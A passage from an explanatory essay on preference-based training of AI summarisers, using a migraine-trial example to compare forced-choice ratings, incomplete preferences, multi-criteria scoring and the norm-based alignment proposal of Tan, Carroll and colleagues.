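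Asking only whether a summary is acceptable can miss improvements, though. If the patient accepts both a clumsy summary and its corrected version, the answers don't show that the correction helped. Once a policy writes acceptable summaries every time, this kind of feedback can't improve it further. Raters could instead compare summaries as before, with the option to answer "neither is better".

Benavoli and colleagues argue that systems that learn from people should allow for incomplete preferences, because forced choices between incomparable answers look like random error.

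Adding a "neither" button isn't enough if the reward model stays the same. A Bradley-Terry model can represent "neither" only as equal scores for A and B, and any small improvement to A would break the tie. More generally, Wang notes that a single weighted score assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

Designers could keep a separate score for each criterion and discard only summaries that another one equals or beats on everything. That removes C, but Wang objects that the rule treats hard and easy choices alike. If the objectives include both preventing an atrocity and eating cake, the rule keeps eating a slice of cake as one of the best options. It would also keep a one-word summary of the migraine trial, since nothing is shorter. Someone still has to decide which trade-offs are acceptable, and a system that must print one summary still has to choose among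 those that are left.

### Standards that suit the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's preferences are the wrong target, and that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. Raters' choices are still useful as evidence of what those norms require. When people compare two summaries for OpenAI, they usually judge which is better as a summary rather than report which they would enjoy more. The paper calls this a judgement of "goodness-of-a-kind".

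The distinction matters for summary C, which might be the most pleasant to read. Someone could like it best and still consider it a bad summary of a medical trial.

For a system that summarises trials for patients, the norms might be that a summary states the size of a benefit as the trial report does, mentions common side effects, and is short enough for a patient to finish. A system for regulators would have other norms, such as reporting how many people dropped out. Patients, doctors and the drug's maker could all help write the norms. Tan and colleagues would let the people most exposed to a harm have more say than a simple majority gives them, partly because they often know more about it. If patients and investors had equal votes, they could choose norms that leave the dizziness out of the summary, although only the patients would experience it.

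This proposal handles disagreements about purpose well, because an investor's preference for brevity is no longer a reason to shorten a patient's summary. Outsiders can also scrutinise written norms, but not a standard taught to raters by example. Designers can still use reward models under the proposal. Tan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks in which people will trade their values against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Much summarising is probably a task of this kind.

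Norms conflict too. "Mention common side effects" conflicts with "be short enough to finish" when a report has nine common side effects, and neither norm specifies how to trade one off against the other. One of Wang's examples, though not about this proposal, illustrates the problem. A hospital system that has to allocate donated livers can rank patients by medical urgency and subtract a fixed penalty for distance from the donor. Once the penalty is set, the rule gives a definite answer for every liver. But choosing the penalty means trading deaths against unequal access across regions, and the rule doesn't determine how to make that trade. Similarly, a norm that summaries must mention any side effect affecting at least 10% of patients settles individual summaries, but only after someone has made the hard choice of where to set the threshold.

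Tan and colleagues don't claim that norms remove hard choices. They write that a good assistant recognises when options are incomparable, doesn't pretend to know which is best, and helps the person decide. A summariser could offer a short version and a long one, or add a line on what it has left out. Either approach respects the patient's judgement, but works only if she learns enough to use her judgement. If the short version doesn't mention side effects, she may not know she has a reason to ask for the long one.

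Raters are also needed to judge whether a summary follows the norms. The norm "State the benefit as the report does" rules out "stops migraines", but people could still disagree about whether it allows "greatly reduces".

### The migraine trial under each approach

Asking raters for faults would help most with A and C. They would write that A leaves out the dizzy spells and that C overstates the result, and a model could correct both, adding only one clause to A. The only complaint about B would be its length, which not every reader would mind. A rubric that listed the same faults would also work, as long as it penalised overstatement and didn't just count the facts included.

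Cleaning the data would catch many of the tired raters who chose C over A by mistake, but not the raters who always trust C's confident tone. It also wouldn't settle the choice between A and B, because the patient and the investor would each answer consistently.

If raters could accept more than one summary, those who noticed the overstatement would reject C, and many would accept both A and B. Their ratings would no longer add a forced choice between A and B to the training data. But if raters accepted A as it is, their ratings would not train the model to add the dizzy spells.

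If a norm for patients' summaries requires them to mention any side effect that affects one in ten people, summary A fails, however many investors like it. B and the corrected version of A both pass, so whoever wrote the norm must then set a length limit or let the patient choose between a sentence and a page.
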